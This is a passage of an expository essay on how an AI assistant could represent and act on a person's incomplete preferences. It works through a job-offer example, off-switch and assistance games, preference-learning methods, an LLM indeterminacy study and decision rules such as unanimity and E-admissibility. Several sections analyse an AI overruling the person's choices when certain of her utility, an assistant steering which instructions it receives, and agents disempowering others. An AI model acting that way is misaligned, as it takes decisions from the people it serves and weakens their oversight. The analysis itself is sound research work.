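Their definition implies a test that can rule out poor discernment. Suppose she prefers A to A−, and A+ (A with a grander job title) to A. If she has one utility function and a threshold, each step up must exceed $\sigma$, so A+ is more than $2\sigma$ above A−. No job can then lie within $\sigma$ of both. If she still can't rank B against either A+ or A−, the reason isn't poor discernment. The small-improvement test with only A and A− can't show this, because B might lie halfway between them.

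### When the AI should leave the choice to her

Researchers have studied the value of asking mostly through assistance games, in which an AI tries to maximise a person's utility but only the person knows what it is. In the best-known version, the off-switch game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then allows or stops the plan. Benavoli and colleagues add a stage in which the AI learns from the person's stated preferences. It starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and updates it on each comparison the person makes.

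The job offers show why deferring to her can be the AI's best action when she has complete preferences. Suppose she currently holds C, and the AI can accept A for her, leave things as they are, or let her decide. The AI assigns probability 0.6 to the career-weighted function and 0.4 to the home-weighted one, so accepting A has an expected value of 6.8 and keeping C has a value of 5. If she decides, and always picks what she prefers, she takes A (worth 10) under the career-weighted function and keeps C (worth 5) under the home-weighted one, for an expected value of 8. Deferring can never do worse than the other two actions here, because her choice is at least as good as either job under whichever function is hers.

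If she picks the wrong job with probability $e$, the value of deferring falls to $8 - 4.2e$, which is still above 6.8 as long as $e$ is less than about 29%. An AI that is certain the career-weighted function is hers values accepting A at 10 and deferring at $10 - 5e$, so it will act without her if there is any chance she will make a mistake.

Benavoli and colleagues prove the general version as their Proposition 1. If the person makes no mistakes, deferring is always optimal for an AI that is uncertain about the person's utility. For an AI that is certain, deferring ties with the best alternative, so any penalty for deferring, however small, means it won't defer. If the person makes mistakes, an AI that is certain never defers, and whether an uncertain one should defer depends on the numbers. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which an AI learned from 30 noisy comparisons. When the AI kept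 only its single best estimate of the person's utility, as an ordinary neural network does, it never deferred.

This result is worrying when combined with forced comparisons. Suppose an AI has learned the function with a weight of 0.6 on career and is certain of it. It values A at 6.8 and B at 5.2, and it expects the woman to pick B 16% of the time. By its estimate, letting her choose is worth about 6.54, less than the 6.8 from accepting A for her. It would therefore overrule her to prevent mistakes, although her choices of B are not mistakes.

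Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people must be able to report that two options are incomparable, and that this restores the case for deferring to them. In their Proposition 5, each action has a list of values, one for each utility function, and the woman accepts the new job only if it is better than the status quo on every value in her list. They claim that deferring to a person who makes no mistakes is then "never dominated", whether or not the AI is uncertain.

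Even where this is correct, it is much weaker than the result for one function. Suppose the AI knows her two functions exactly. Accepting A gives her utilities of 10 and 2. If the AI defers, she keeps C, because she doesn't rank A above it, and gets 5 and 5. Neither outcome dominates the other, so the AI has no reason to leave the choice to her rather than accept A. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that an AI remains undecided in such cases. They expect it to defer more often because several functions are harder to learn than one, but they don't prove this.

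For an uncertain AI, the claim appears to be false. Suppose the AI doesn't know what a new job, D, would mean to her. With equal probability, D's career-weighted and home-weighted numbers are 10 and 2, or 2 and 10, so accepting D is worth 6 on average by each function. If the AI defers, she keeps C in either case, because D is never better by both functions. She then gets 5 and 5, so deferring is dominated by accepting D.

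The published proof applies the argument about averages to each function separately. That would work if deferring got her the better of the two values on every function, but it doesn't if she keeps the status quo whenever the functions conflict. The problem also arises with the normal distributions that Benavoli and colleagues use, so it doesn't depend on my choice of two extreme cases. If a new job's advantage over the old one is independent across functions, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on each, accepting the job gains her 1 on each function, while deferring gains her only about 0.91.

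It doesn't follow that the AI should accept D. Whatever D means to her, she doesn't prefer it to C, and the AI knows this. D looks better only if the AI first averages over its hypotheses about her and then checks whether the resulting utility functions all favor D. If it works out her preference under each hypothesis before averaging, it finds zero probability that she prefers D. An AI that is uncertain about someone's incomplete preferences has to average last, or it may attribute to her a preference she doesn't have.

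Benavoli and colleagues claim that deferring is always dominated when an AI is certain of a person's preferences and the person makes mistakes. This holds if an action is acceptable only when at least one of the utility functions ranks it top. It can fail if an action counts as dominated only when another is better under every function. Suppose A is worth 10 and 2 under two functions, C is worth 5 and 5, and the person's errors split the outcome evenly between them. Deferring is then worth 7.5 and 3.5, and neither A nor C is better under both functions.

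Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using incompleteness more directly, in the AI's own preferences. An assistant that earns reward for carrying out whatever instruction it currently has, and adds up that reward over time, has an incentive to steer its user towards instructions that are easy to satisfy. If it instead had complete preferences among outcomes with the same schedule of instructions, and left all other pairs unranked, it would have no reliable reason to influence which instructions it gets. They credit the underlying idea to Elliott Thornley's work on AI systems that don't resist being shut down. They grant that uncertainty about the user's utility might also remove the incentive, and that nobody yet knows how to engineer such gaps in an AI's preferences at scale.

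### Recording that a person can't compare

One way to avoid forced comparisons is to let people select more than one option. The woman would select only A from A and A−, but A, B and C from all four jobs. Benavoli and colleagues show how to learn utility functions from such selections, using a simulated person who has two utility functions over options numbered from 1 to 9. Given options 2.8 and 6.8, this person selects only 6.8, which scores higher on both functions (9.47 and 3.05, against 7.25 and 1.79). Given 5.2 and 6.8, the person selects both, because 5.2 scores lower on the first function (9.1) but higher on the second (8.88). After 100 choices from 60 options, the learned functions closely followed the true ones.

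The AI in this example has a probability distribution over pairs of utility functions. The pair represents the person's incomplete preferences, and the spread of the distribution represents the AI's uncertainty about which pair is correct. More data reduce that uncertainty but don't make the person's preferences complete. From choices among sure options, the method recovers only the order of the utilities within each function. It also assumes that no two options have equal utility. Without this assumption, a person who returns both A and B might be indifferent between them, and the data would look the same.

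Drago and colleagues avoid this confusion by offering four labels. A person compares two courses of behaviour and says that the first is better, that the second is better, that they are equal, or that they are incomparable. With two objectives, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the amounts by which the first option leads on each. Every label gets a score:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{first better:}\quad & \tfrac12(\delta_1 + \delta_2) \\
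\text{second better:}\quad & -\tfrac12(\delta_1 + \delta_2) \\
\text{equal:}\quad & \alpha \\
\text{incomparable:}\quad & \tfrac{\gamma}{\sqrt2}\,|\delta_1 - \delta_2| + \beta
\end{aligned}
$$

The probability of a label is proportional to the exponential of its score. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers, and $\gamma$ describes how sensitive she is to conflict. For A against A−, the leads are 1 and 1, so there is no conflict and "first better" becomes more likely. For A against B, the leads are 8 and −8. Their sum is zero but their difference is 16, so "incomparable" becomes by far the most likely label unless $\gamma$ is very small. The difference between the leads also appears in Benavoli and colleagues' lemma, where it makes a person's forced choices look noisy, whereas a fourth label lets her report it.

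The extra label makes learning harder. The usual model of pairwise choice has a convex loss (the measure of misfit that training reduces), shaped like a bowl, so training that keeps going downhill ends at the bottom. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a convex loss. Large conflicts in either direction should get the label "incomparable", while the case halfway between them, where there is no difference, should get "equal". The loss for "incomparable" must then be low on both sides and high in the middle, which is impossible for a convex function. Training may therefore stop at a solution that isn't the best, and the bound they prove on the resulting error grows with how often the person reports incomparability.

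They also determine how much can be learned from the labels. With two objectives, knowing exactly how often the person gives each label identifies everything about the objectives except which is which and the size of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives produce the same labels. The sum of the objectives can always be identified, but only because the assumed formula for the labels puts the objectives on a common scale.

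The unknown size of the conflict can affect which options the learned functions agree on. The labels don't determine $\gamma$, so Drago and colleagues fix it in advance at a value at least as high as the true one. Suppose they set it five times too high. A leads C by 5 on career and trails by 3 on home, which is an average lead of 1 with a spread of 4 either way. To match the woman's labels, the model must shrink the spread to 0.8, which makes the leads 1.8 and 0.2, both positive. The learned functions then unanimously rank A above C, even though she can't rank them and the model correctly predicts that she will say so.

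With two objectives, every option that maximises a weighted average of the learned functions also maximises some weighted average of her own, so the error doesn't lead the AI to an option that is worse by both of her utility functions. But it does leave out some options she would want to consider. An AI that needs to know where her preferences are incomplete would do better to rely on the predicted labels than on agreement between the learned functions.

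The designer also has to know how many objectives there are. Drago and colleagues think this is reasonable when engineers can list the objectives, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. It is less reasonable for a person's whole life, and finding the smallest number of utility functions that fits a given incomplete ranking is computationally intractable in general.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues survey other ways for an AI to represent preferences with gaps. A complete list of the person's comparisons would be exact but enormous, and it couldn't be used to compare options that aren't on it. Vector-valued rewards are more compact and give each outcome several numbers, as the two columns for the job offers do. Conditional preference networks store statements such as "if the hours are the same, she prefers the more interesting work", and leave two options unranked when no chain of such statements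 connects them.

Interval-valued utilities, another option on their list, give each outcome a range. They represent this woman's preferences badly if each range runs from a job's lowest number to its highest. A and B both range from 2 to 10, and A− ranges from 1 to 9. If one job is better only when its whole range lies above the other's, A is no longer better than A−. If it is better when both ends of its range are higher, B is better than A−, and A and B are tied. A range shows how much the functions disagree about a job but not which function gave which number, which we need to know to distinguish a small improvement from a conflict.

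Besides these ways of storing the result, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling how people arrive at it, in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Her preferences have a gap when the second stage fails for some pair of options. On this model, an AI that sees only the decision can't tell whether the weighing succeeded, which is the same problem that forced comparisons have.

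### Language models and unranked pairs

Many people now ask language models such questions, and may just tell the model what they prefer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice when stated preferences don't settle a question. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B lists of preferences and asked, for example, whether a person prefers one item to another. They matched each answerable question with an unanswerable one, and gave a model credit on the unanswerable question only if it indicated that the answer could not be determined.

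All four models did much worse on the questions without an answer, and in several settings they got almost none right. The gap was smallest when an item was missing from a list, and largest for comparisons in which nothing was missing and the model had to work out that no answer followed. Models got no credit for answers that named the assumption behind them, but counting those answers as correct barely changed the gap.

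In one task, the models were given a person's ranking of single items and had to compare bundles of them. If one bundle holds her first and fourth choices and another her second and third, her ranking doesn't determine which bundle she prefers. On almost every such pair, all four models picked the bundle with the better top item, usually without mentioning that this was an assumption. They did so even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20. In effect, the models completed the person's preferences with a lexicographic rule, which lets any advantage in the best item outweigh everything else, and few people would accept this rule for jobs.

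A second task gave a model a set of comparisons and asked about a pair of items that a chain of those comparisons might or might not connect. Claude and Gemini tended to pick one item even when there was no chain, sometimes by counting how many items each of the two beat. An assistant that did this would invent preferences for the woman. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and call two items incomparable when a chain did connect them, so an assistant like them would miss some preferences that follow from what she had told it.

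The models recognised more of the undetermined questions when the prompt listed "there is not enough information to decide" as a possible answer. On the second task, this helped Gemini detect them but led Claude to choose that option even when the question had an answer. The three commercial models have since had successors, which may do better.

The study treats every unranked pair as a lack of information, including pairs that Hosseini and colleagues call incomparable. This is fair as a test of logic, because the models knew only what the prompt told them. But "not enough information" is right only when the assistant doesn't know the person's preferences, and it gives the assistant a reason to find out more. If the woman has already said that she can't rank A and B, the correct answer is that she prefers neither, and no information is missing. The study doesn't test whether a model can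 tell an incomplete preference from an unknown one. Its results suggest that the models often failed at the easier task of noticing that they had no ranking to report.

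## Acting only when every utility function agrees

An AI that knows the woman can't rank A and B still has to decide how to respond to the two offers. A cautious policy is the unanimity rule, under which the AI leaves the status quo only for an option that every function in the utility set $U$ ranks higher. If she holds A−, the AI accepts A for her, because both functions give A the higher number. If she holds A, the AI turns down B. *Why Not Subagents?* describes the same behaviour in an agent made of two subagents with different tastes in toppings. Each can veto a trade, so the agent gives up its current topping only for one that both prefer.

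With some utility sets, the rule blocks changes she wants. She prefers A+, with its grander job title, to A, but the home-weighted function ranks the two equally, so an AI that needs a higher number on every function would keep her in A. If the AI instead uses one of the sets Gorno proved to exist, which contain only Aumann utilities, it makes a change exactly when she strictly prefers it.

### Bewley's inertia assumption

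The rule goes back to Truman Bewley's theory of incomplete beliefs. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, Bewley (2002) dropped completeness and added an assumption he called inertia, under which a person stays with the status quo unless she prefers an alternative to it. He credited the rest of the theory to Aumann and others, but knew of nobody who had stated or defended inertia. Without it, he wrote, choices between incomparable alternatives would be arbitrary.

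The woman in the earlier example couldn't rank the start-up job against a steady job worth 5 because she puts the company's chance of success between 30% and 60%. If she holds the steady job, inertia keeps her in it. She would move only if success were worth more than about 16.7 instead of 10, so that even a 30% chance of it was worth more than 5. If she already works at the start-up, she stays there too, unless someone offers her a steady job worth more than 6, the most the start-up job could be worth. Bewley used probability ranges like hers to explain why people who disagree about the future so rarely bet against each other. Two people will bet on an event only if one's lowest probability for it is above the other's highest.

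Bewley called inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it, and granted that it would be equally rational to choose something incomparable with the status quo. He proved that if new opportunities are independent of the rest of a person's life, she has at least one unbeaten lifetime plan that shows inertia. He also argued that inertia protects her from a series of swaps that would cost her money. A designer who wants an AI to follow the unanimity rule therefore needs a reason for choosing it over other permissible rules.

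One reason to require unanimity is that an assistant acts on someone else's behalf. If every function in $U$ favours a change, so does every weighted average of them, so the change is an improvement whatever weights she might later settle on. The earlier AI, with a weight of 0.4 on career, gave up A for a 40% chance of B and a 60% chance of A−. An AI that requires unanimity keeps A, because the gamble's career-weighted value is only 6.2, compared with 10 for A. The rule also doesn't need a common scale, because it compares numbers only within each function.

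### How often the functions agree

The cost of the rule is that the AI may seldom do anything. Suppose that $k$ functions rank a random pair of options independently, and that each is equally likely to favour either option. The chance that all of them favour the first option is $2^{-k}$, and the chance that all of them favour the second is the same. They therefore agree with probability

$$2 \cdot 2^{-k} = 2^{1-k}.$$

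If each utility function is independently and equally likely to prefer either of two options, the chance that all of them agree is 50% for two functions, 6.25% for five and about 0.2% for ten. Only half of these agreements favour leaving the status quo, so an AI that acts only when all ten functions agree would accept about one random offer in a thousand.

Assuming independence underestimates agreement for most people, because a job with good colleagues and a short commute is better for nearly everything they care about. Suppose each function's gap between two options is the sum of a part shared by all the functions and a part of its own, all drawn independently from the same bell curve centred at zero. All $k$ functions then favour the first option exactly when the shared part is larger than the negative of every separate part. By symmetry, these negatives have the same distribution as the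 shared part, so the shared part is the largest of the $k+1$ numbers with probability $1/(k+1)$. The functions are equally likely to all favour the second option, so the chance of agreement is $2/(k+1)$.

| Functions | Agreement if independent | Agreement with a shared part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |

Actual agreement may be higher. The subjects who bet on the word of the day left only about 3% of pairs unranked, although those were simple gambles for small sums. But the calculation does show that adding a function to the set can only block changes. A weighted average of existing functions blocks nothing new, but if a designer isn't sure what the woman cares about and adds a few extra functions to be safe, the AI will do less for her.

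### Who sets the starting point

An AI that starts at A, B or C stays there. The only move it ever makes among the four jobs is from A− to A. Two women with identical preferences could therefore use the same assistant and end up with very different lives, because they had different jobs when they switched it on.

If the woman has no job, and unemployment scores 0 on both functions, all four offers are better than the status quo. An AI that considers offers as they arrive will accept the first and keep it, unless the first is A− and A comes later. An employer could therefore hire her just by making its offer early. An AI that considers all four at once needs another way to choose among them, because the rule only compares each offer with unemployment.

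The status quo may be what she plans to do rather than what she has now. In Bewley's main version, a person compares new options with what she had already planned. If the woman is about to leave A for B when C becomes available, the baseline is B, and an AI that used A instead might cancel her resignation. Using her plans makes the baseline more her own, but nobody plans for everything. Bewley describes a borrower who ignores the small chance that someone will later offer her insurance. When the offer comes, she declines it because her probabilities don't all favor accepting, although a plan to borrow slightly more and accept the insurance would have been better by every one of them.

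Often someone else sets the baseline. *On Deciding When to Decide* (Gilboa and Wang, 2017) considers an employee who doesn't know how much to pay into her pension. If a benevolent administration made the most common choice the default, she might do well to accept it, although people who copy each other can all end up with a poor choice. Such a default deserves some weight as evidence of what other people chose, which is a different reason from inertia. A default deserves much less weight if whoever set it stands to gain. Suppose the employee has a subscription that renews itself each year, and cancelling it would save her money but lose her a service she occasionally enjoys. Her utility functions may disagree about cancelling, so an AI that acts only when they all agree would let the subscription renew forever.

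Inaction also has consequences. If the AI lets the deadline for B pass, she loses B just as she would if it had declined the offer. There is still some reason to treat inaction differently from action, because people usually hold an assistant more responsible for changes it makes than for ones it fails to make, and she can often make a change later herself. The AI therefore has good reason to wait when waiting keeps her options open, but more reason to ask her when an offer is about to expire.

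### Accepting a coin flip but neither prize

The woman prefers a fair coin flip between A and B to C, although she ranks neither job against C. If she holds C, the AI therefore turns down both A and B but accepts the coin flip. Suppose the coin gives her B. The AI has moved her from C to B, which it refused to do directly and which lowers her utility by 3 on the career-weighted function. It won't move her back, because B is better than C on the home-weighted function. The promise that no change goes against an open ranking therefore holds for the gamble but not for its result.

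This preference for the coin flip may well seem baseless. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman gives the example of Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. A coin toss will either give her four matchsticks and take two marbles, or give her four marbles and take two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, but she prefers neither result to what she has. If she prefers the toss, she violates a principle Lederman calls Negative Dominance, which requires anyone who prefers one gamble to another to prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second. Unless Mira enjoys coin tosses as such, it is hard to see what could explain her preference.

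Lederman then shows how hard it is to avoid this preference. Mira values each collection in proportion to its size and neither seeks nor avoids risk, so a coin toss that wins or loses her four matchsticks leaves her indifferent, and so does one for four marbles. By independence, she is also indifferent to the roll of a four-sided die that combines the two. Writing matchsticks first, its results are

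$$(4,0),\quad (-4,0),\quad (0,4),\quad (0,-4).$$

Now add four marbles to the result that costs her matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the one that costs her marbles. The results become

$$(4,0),\quad (-4,4),\quad (0,4),\quad (4,-4),$$

and she must prefer this die to what she has. Two of its results, $(-4,4)$ and $(0,4)$, differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of them is as good to her as their average, $(-2,4)$. In the same way, $(4,0)$ and $(4,-4)$ average to $(4,-2)$. The improved die is therefore as good as the original coin toss, and she must prefer that too. Lederman considers giving up Negative Dominance and, alternatively, a new theory that gives up independence, and he is not fully satisfied with either.

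Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, would give up Negative Dominance. They imagine a job that offers a choice between a sure package of \$160,000 with 35 days of holiday and a coin flip between two others, \$100,000 with 55 days and \$200,000 with 5 days. The coin flip averages \$150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts would presumably prefer the sure package, since it is better on average for both. Yet she may not prefer it to either package in the coin flip. Her preference for it over the coin flip still has a basis in the money and the holidays. Francis and Gustafsson think that Negative Dominance treats overall rankings as if they mattered in themselves, when she cares about the considerations behind them.

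This explains well how a person could prefer the coin flip to C. This woman may not, because her preferences may violate independence, as many people's do. An AI that has inferred her utility set from other choices therefore has good reason to ask her before choosing her career by coin flip.

### A bonus in one of two boxes

The philosopher Caspar Hare found a closely related problem in *Take the sugar* (2010), where a person can't rank the options even when one of them is slightly improved. In a version with the job offers, a coin toss has put offer A into one of two closed boxes and offer B into the other, and the woman doesn't know which is where. One box also holds a small signing bonus, worth 0.5 on each function.

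| Coin | Bonus box | Plain box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A and bonus (10.5, 2.5) | B (2, 10) |
| Tails | B and bonus (2.5, 10.5) | A (10, 2) |
| Average | (6.5, 6.5) | (6, 6) |

The bonus box has the higher expected utility on both functions. But whichever way the coin fell, the woman can't rank the two boxes' contents. If she holds the plain box, an AI that follows the unanimity rule swaps it for the bonus box as long as it doesn't know how the coin fell, and refuses to swap once it does. The AI therefore has a reason not to look, because although looking has no direct downside, it lowers her expected utility from 6.5 to 6 on both functions unless the AI commits to the swap first.

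Bales, Cohen and Handfield set out Hare's arguments on both sides in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. One argument for taking the box with the bonus is that she knows of a reason to take it and of no reason to take the other. Another is that if there were only one box, with A or B in it, she would obviously take it with the bonus rather than without, and her chances of each result would be the same as they are with two boxes. The argument against is that she knows she would have no preference if she could see inside the boxes, so surely she may take either one without looking. Hare leaned towards taking the bonus. His theory, prospectism, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on some completion of her preferences, and no completion favours the plain box.

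Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends a constraint that every theory then available for sets of functions violates. As Francis and Gustafsson report her argument, a decision theory is meant to get us better final results, and the woman is certain that the bonus box won't get her a better result than the plain box would. Concern for results therefore can't justify requiring her to take the bonus box. Bales and colleagues defend a similar principle, Competitiveness, which permits any option whose result would be no worse than the alternatives' results, however the facts turn out.

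Bales and colleagues also argue against the claim that the bonus is her only reason. In their example, a charity puts a voucher for a suit shop in one box and a voucher for a casual clothes shop in the other, and adds a dollar to the right-hand box. If the coin landed heads, the charity also adds a suit to each box. The person badly wants casual clothes together with a suit, and only the left-hand box can give her both. If she lists the vouchers, the suit and the dollar as separate reasons, only the dollar favours a particular box, and it favours the wrong one. The example refutes the argument from separate reasons but not the argument from utility functions, because utility functions assign numbers to whole outcomes and so can all rank the left-hand box higher.

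Bales and colleagues also object that, surprisingly, the odds matter with two boxes but not with one. With one box, the woman should take the bonus whether a coin or a die decided what is in the box. With two boxes, prospectism requires her to take the bonus only when the odds are nearly even. In the job example, the bonus box has the higher expected utility on every function if the chance that it holds A is between about 47% and 53%. If the chance is one in six, it has the higher expected utility on some functions and the lower on others. But at one in six, taking the bonus box mostly means taking B instead of A, and the woman can't rank those two. A small bonus shouldn't settle that choice, so this sensitivity to the odds seems right.

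A principle that Ryan Doody accepts in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019) raises a harder case for the utility functions. It permits choosing an option that is never worse than the alternative and in some circumstances better. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that a clerk mixed up the letters, leaving A− without a bonus in the bonus box and A in the plain one, and that heads and tails otherwise have a 40% chance each. She can rank the contents only if there was a mix-up, and then the plain box is better, so Doody's principle permits her to take it. Yet the bonus box still has the higher average under both utility functions, at 7 and 5.4 compared with 6.8 and 5.2 for the plain box.

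Francis and Gustafsson reply that reasoning case by case causes problems if it supports preferences as well as permissions, and they think Doody's reasons support both. An example involves three gambles, each with three equally likely results.

| Gamble | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | A− |
| Second | A− | A | B |
| Third | B | A− | A |

The first gamble is better than the second in case 1, and she can't rank them in the other two cases. If she ignores the cases where she can't rank the gambles, she must prefer the first to the second. By the same reasoning, she must prefer the second to the third and the third to the first. These preferences form a cycle, even though all three gambles give her the same chances of the same jobs.

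They also argue directly that it shouldn't matter to her which way a coin assigns A and B. Let N be having no job, which is worse than A and B in every respect, so that she can compare each with N easily. They assume that when a fair coin decides between A and N, she doesn't care which side of the coin brings which, and likewise for B and N. They also assume that she can ignore any case in which two gambles have the same result. Starting from a gamble with the results A, B, N in three equally likely cases, she can then swap two results at a time:

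$$(A,B,N) \sim (N,B,A) \sim (B,N,A) \sim (B,A,N).$$

The first and last gambles both give N in case 3, so that case doesn't affect her preference between them. She must therefore be indifferent between getting A in case 1 and B in case 2, and getting B in case 1 and A in case 2. This makes the plain box as good to her as a box with the jobs swapped, which would hold A on heads and B on tails. The bonus box is better than the swapped box whichever way the coin fell.

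A defender of Competitiveness has to reject one of these steps, and each is harder to give up than the permission to take the plain box. The question doesn't arise for an AI that represents the woman by a set of utility functions. A lottery in this theory is only a list of outcomes with their probabilities, so the plain box and its mirror image are the same lottery. Her preferences may not fit this theory, but then the AI's mistake was to represent her by a set of utility functions.

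Taking the bonus doesn't commit anyone to the coin flip from C. Lederman points out that Hare's puzzle depends on which results coincide, while the puzzle about Mira remains however one rearranges the prizes. A designer could therefore have an AI accept the bonus box but refuse to gamble C for A or B. Lederman shows that this AI would violate independence or fail to value gains in proportion to their size.

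### Should an AI's objective have gaps?

An AI that follows the unanimity rule acts on a partial order, which is a ranking with gaps. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argued that AI systems should have partially ordered or probabilistic objectives whenever they make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. He started from population ethics rather than one person's indecision. Population ethics compares outcomes that differ in how many people exist and in their levels of welfare. He used theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius rather than Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, because Arrow's assumptions may not apply to AI systems.

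One of these theorems shows that four attractive principles can't all hold in a complete ranking. According to the first, if a very happy population becomes even happier and a great many people are added whose lives are barely worth living, the outcome is no worse, because nobody loses and the new lives are good. According to the second, if enough people have been added, it would be at least as good for everyone to have the same very low positive welfare. The third implies that it would be better still if they were all slightly happier. But according to the fourth, the original happy population can be at least as good as any population with very low welfare. These comparisons form a circle, so no transitive ranking can include them all.

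Eckersley proved that a partial order can avoid contradicting any comparison in such a circle only by leaving at least two of them unranked. If it left out just one, the others would imply the reverse of that comparison by transitivity. He also considered an AI that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the $n$ comparisons in the circle, so their probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. At least one comparison therefore has a probability of $1/n$ or more of being violated, which is 25% for a circle of four.

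Little of this applies to the woman with the job offers. Her preferences contain no cycle, and her inability to rank A and B doesn't come from a conflict between principles she finds compelling. If she did hold all four of Arrhenius's principles firmly, her preferences would be cyclic instead of incomplete, and no set of utility functions could represent them. She could remove the cycle by suspending judgment on two comparisons, or by rejecting one principle and keeping a complete ranking. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build a system that rejects one, because people disagree deeply about which one to reject. That disagreement is a good reason for caution in a system that allocates a hospital's resources among many patients, but a weaker one in a personal assistant, because the woman can decide for herself to reject a principle.

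Eckersley also says the greatest difficulty with partial orders is knowing how to act on them. He lists six responses, none of which he considers ideal: doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option, treating the unranked options as equally good, and doing research to break the tie. The unanimity rule prescribes doing nothing, but he notes that a system can also violate an ethical principle through inaction.

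He ends by conjecturing, without proof, that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others. He also conjectures that agents with uncertain objectives won't, except against those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Gaps in a ranking seem a weak safeguard against disempowerment. The woman's utility functions rank A and B differently, but they may all assign higher utility to her having more money, more influence and fewer rivals for a job, and an AI that acts on unanimity would be free to pursue all three.

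## Choosing any option that is not beaten

An AI that acts only on unanimity favours whatever the woman already has. A more permissive policy treats all her options alike and lets the AI choose any option that no other available option beats. One option beats another if every function in the utility set assigns the first at least as high a number as the second, and at least one function assigns it a higher number.

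### Best and unbeaten

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if no available option beats it. Of the four job offers, A beats A−, but the woman can't rank A, B and C against each other, so all three are maximal. None is optimal, because none is at least as good as the other two, so an AI instructed to find her best job could not do it.

Sen (2016) argues in *Reason and Justice* that a person can finish reasoning about a choice without finding an optimal option. In his example, Ashraf can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh but kill nobody, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. However hard he thinks, Ashraf may be unable to rank these two outcomes or to call them equally bad. If he is still sure that either is better than the destruction of all Iraq, he can sensibly accept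 either of them but nothing worse.

Sen also retells the story of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks. Sen prefers to think that the ass couldn't work out which haystack was better, rather than that it was indifferent between them, as people often assume. In this reading, the ass died because it held out for an "optimal choice". Choosing either haystack would have been defensible, but starving was not, because it was worse than both.

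The donkey story is an argument against inaction only when some available option beats inaction. If the woman is unemployed, all four offers beat unemployment, so an AI that lets every deadline pass because it can't find a best job repeats the donkey's mistake. But if she already holds C, keeping it is maximal, and doing nothing is as defensible as moving her to A or B.

Seamus Bradley (2015) proves in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* that if preferences are transitive and at least one option is optimal, the maximal options are exactly the optimal ones. A maximal option, being unbeaten, must tie with any optimal one, so by transitivity it is at least as good as every other option.

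Sen accepts that when several maximal options remain, we can't choose among them by reasoning alone, and he doesn't regard this as a fault. Bradley compares using such a rule to a vegetarian striking the meat dishes off a menu. The remaining dishes are all meat-free, but they need not be equally good.

### First by some weighting

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a different rule in 1974. He argues in *Hard Choices* that people often have to choose before they have balanced their values against each other, and that a rational act then only has to be "admissible", not optimal. An option is E-admissible ("E" for expectation) if it has the highest expected utility under at least one function in the utility set. The set includes all weighted averages of its members.

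To apply this rule to the job offers, let $w$ be the weight on the career-weighted function and $1-w$ the weight on the home-weighted one. The values are

$$A:\; 2 + 8w, \qquad B:\; 10 - 8w, \qquad C:\; 5.$$

A is ahead of C when $w$ is above 3/8, and B is ahead of C when $w$ is below 5/8. Every weight satisfies at least one of these conditions, so C never comes first. C is therefore maximal but not E-admissible.

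*Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, a 2018 review, distinguishes maximality from E-admissibility by what each requires of a permissible option. Under maximality, an option may rely on a different function against each rival. C is therefore permissible because it ranks above A on the home-weighted function and above B on the career-weighted one. E-admissibility requires a single function that ranks the option at least as high as all its rivals.

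If C scored 7 on both functions instead of 5, it would come first for any $w$ between 3/8 and 5/8, although her comparisons between the sure jobs would be the same. An AI applying Levi's rule therefore has to know how she ranks lotteries over the jobs, even if nobody is offering her one. The AI doesn't need a common scale for the two functions, because multiplying one by 100 changes which weights put an option first but not whether any weight does.

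Levi's rule can also permit an option that another one beats. Offer A′, which is A with one more late evening a month, scores 10 on the career-weighted function and 1 on the home-weighted one. It ties with A for first on the career-weighted function, so it is E-admissible even though A beats it. This happens because ranking the offers by the career-weighted function alone gives the home-weighted function zero weight. An AI that adopts a single function can make the same mistake.

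| Offer | Career-weighted | Home-weighted | Maximal | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | yes | yes |
| A′ | 10 | 1 | no | yes |
| A− | 9 | 1 | no | no |
| B | 2 | 10 | yes | yes |
| C | 5 | 5 | yes | no |

In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) state that every E-admissible option is maximal. This is true on their definition, which rejects an option only if a rival is better by every function in the set. A does not rule out A′ on that definition, because the two tie on career. Seamus Bradley repairs the rule by discarding any E-admissible option that another option beats. An AI should do the same, since there is no reason to choose A′ when A is available.

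### What a coin toss changes

If the AI can also choose lotteries over the offers, a fair coin toss between A and B beats C, and both rules reject C.

Schervish and colleagues extend a result by the statistician Peter Walley to show that this agreement holds whenever the available options include all lotteries over them and the set of functions is closed, meaning that it contains its own limits. Under these conditions, if no function ranks an option first, some other available option is better according to every function.

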